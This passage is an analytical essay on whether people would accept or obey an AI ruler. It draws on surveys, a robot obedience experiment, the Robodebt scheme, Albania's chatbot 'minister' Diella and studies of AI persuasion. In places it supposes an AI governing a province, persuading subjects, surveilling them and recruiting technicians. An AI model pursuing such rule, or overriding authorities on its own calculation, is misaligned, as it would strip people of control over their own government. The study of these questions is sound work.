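People's opinions of AI are a poor guide to their behaviour. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority without human supervision. About half would give it no part in these decisions. Yet the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 per cent in under two years, while the share who were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 per cent. Almost a third of workers said their job required them to use it. Using a tool differs from obeying a ruler, but this requirement shows how an employer can make people go along with something whatever they think of it.

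One of the few direct tests of whether people obey a machine is *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013). Cormier, Newman and colleagues gave people the dull job of renaming computer files and urged them to continue whenever they wanted to stop. With a human giving the orders, 86 per cent kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent when a small robot gave them. Fewer than thirty people took part, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The robot was at a disadvantage, like the foreign rulers in Horne and Hechter's laboratory, but nearly half the people it commanded obeyed it even though it could not punish them. They may have been obeying the scientists they assumed were behind it.

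From the mid-2010s, the Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme used an automated system to compare welfare payments with tax records and demand money from people who had supposedly been overpaid. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it often charged people who owed nothing, and many of them paid. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it announced A$721 million in refunds.

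People obeyed an automated demand, but they were not accepting an AI as their ruler. Some probably believed the letters because they came from a government department. Others knew that the state could send debt collectors or keep their tax refunds. In the rule of thumb for obedience, the duty *m* was felt toward the Australian state, which could also impose the penalty *F*.

### Albania's AI minister

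In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister and said it would take over awarding government contracts. The country's information society agency had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) explains in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Rama promised that Diella would make the process free of corruption, and Genoa had hired its *podestà* for a similar reason.

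Diella had less power than its title suggested. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human remained in charge. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and protested noisily when the government played a video of Diella in parliament.

That December, a court put the director of the agency behind Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. In January, Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asked who is in charge when algorithms shape a government's decisions. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that Rama still defended Diella at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, saying it was meant to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

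Diella gave ordinary people no orders, so the case is weak evidence about whether Albanians would obey an AI. It is better evidence about whether a government can use an AI's reputation to improve its own. Lugard used the emirs' standing to make British rule more acceptable, and Rama seems to have hoped that an impartial machine would do the same for his government. But people have little reason to believe a machine is impartial if they distrust those who build and run it, and prosecutors suspected one of those people of the kind of corruption Diella was supposed to prevent.

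### Could an AI talk people into accepting it?

An AI ruler might try to persuade people that it had a right to rule. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. The most persuasive version moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. When the researchers questioned some participants again a month later, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained.

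AI can also make an unwelcome decision seem fairer. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026), an AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed those experiences beside predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, using the display raised trust and the perceived legitimacy of decisions, even though everyone saw decisions that went against their own preferences. Fulay designed the tool to help groups decide together, but a ruler could use something similar to make people feel consulted about decisions it had already made.

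Both studies measured attitudes. Changing someone's mind about a policy is also easier than convincing him that he owes a ruler obedience. If persuasion did produce a felt duty, it would lower the cost of enforcement like any other, but perhaps not for long. In the invented province, a felt duty worth 6 lets the ruler check 10 per cent of households instead of 25. Suppose a conversation with an AI produces that duty and it fades as opinions did in Britain. After a month it is worth 2.4, so the ruler has to check 19 per cent:

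(10 − 2.4) / 40 = 0.19

If each check costs 20, the yearly saving falls from 3 million to 1.2 million unless the AI repeats the conversation. An AI could repeat it cheaply, but people would weigh its arguments against what they saw for themselves. The residents of Dar es Salaam who paid a levy and found no soap in the hospitals would have been hard to persuade. Each time people use a good hospital, they are reminded why they should pay.

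The AI would also struggle to find out whether its persuasion had worked. People who know that it is watching them have good reason to say it has convinced them, even if it hasn't. This is another case of Kuran's preference falsification, and the AI's own surveillance might produce answers that mislead it.

### Effective government, fair government

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) shows how far people expect governments that use AI to meet Hechter's two conditions, effectiveness and fairness. In a 2025 survey across its member countries, people said how confident they were that government use of AI would have certain results:

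| Expected result | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People are more likely to believe that AI will be effective than that it will be fair. Over a third were not confident of any of the six results. Those who trusted their government were usually more optimistic about its use of AI, which suggests that some of the trust in AI is trust in the people using it. An AI that removed those people from government might lose that part of the public's trust.

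An AI could still meet part of Hechter's standard of fairness. It could apply the same rule to everyone, explain each decision and hear appeals at any hour. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 33 per cent of respondents said they would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than have a longer meeting in person. Far fewer would let an AI write the rules. One of the most widely shared reasons for refusing was that "we humans are the ones affected" and the AI is not.

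Governing better does not answer the objection to AI rule itself, because in Levi's terms that objection is a moral principle, and no justification for AI rule could be consistent with it. Human conquerors could become less foreign over time, as the Normans did in England. An AI could not marry into its subjects' families, but the Manchus also mostly stayed separate from their subjects in China, and their dynasty still lasted.

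Hechter's examples are a poor guide to an AI ruler, because local governments could in principle dismiss the Chinese customs staff and the *podestà*. The surveys are also limited, because they record the opinions of people who have never lived under an AI and can still refuse one. People who had grown up under an AI government might come to see it as normal, as Weber's idea of traditional authority would suggest. They might also stop expecting anything else, and it would be hard to tell the two apart with a survey.

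An AI ruler that depended on only 1,000 technicians, as in the earlier example, would not need most people's approval. If 3.7 per cent of the province's million households were happy to let an AI decide for them, the ruler could recruit from 37,000 households. More people might help it in a crisis, since 28 per cent of those surveyed in 2025 agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. The ruler would still have to find supporters with the right skills, or train them.
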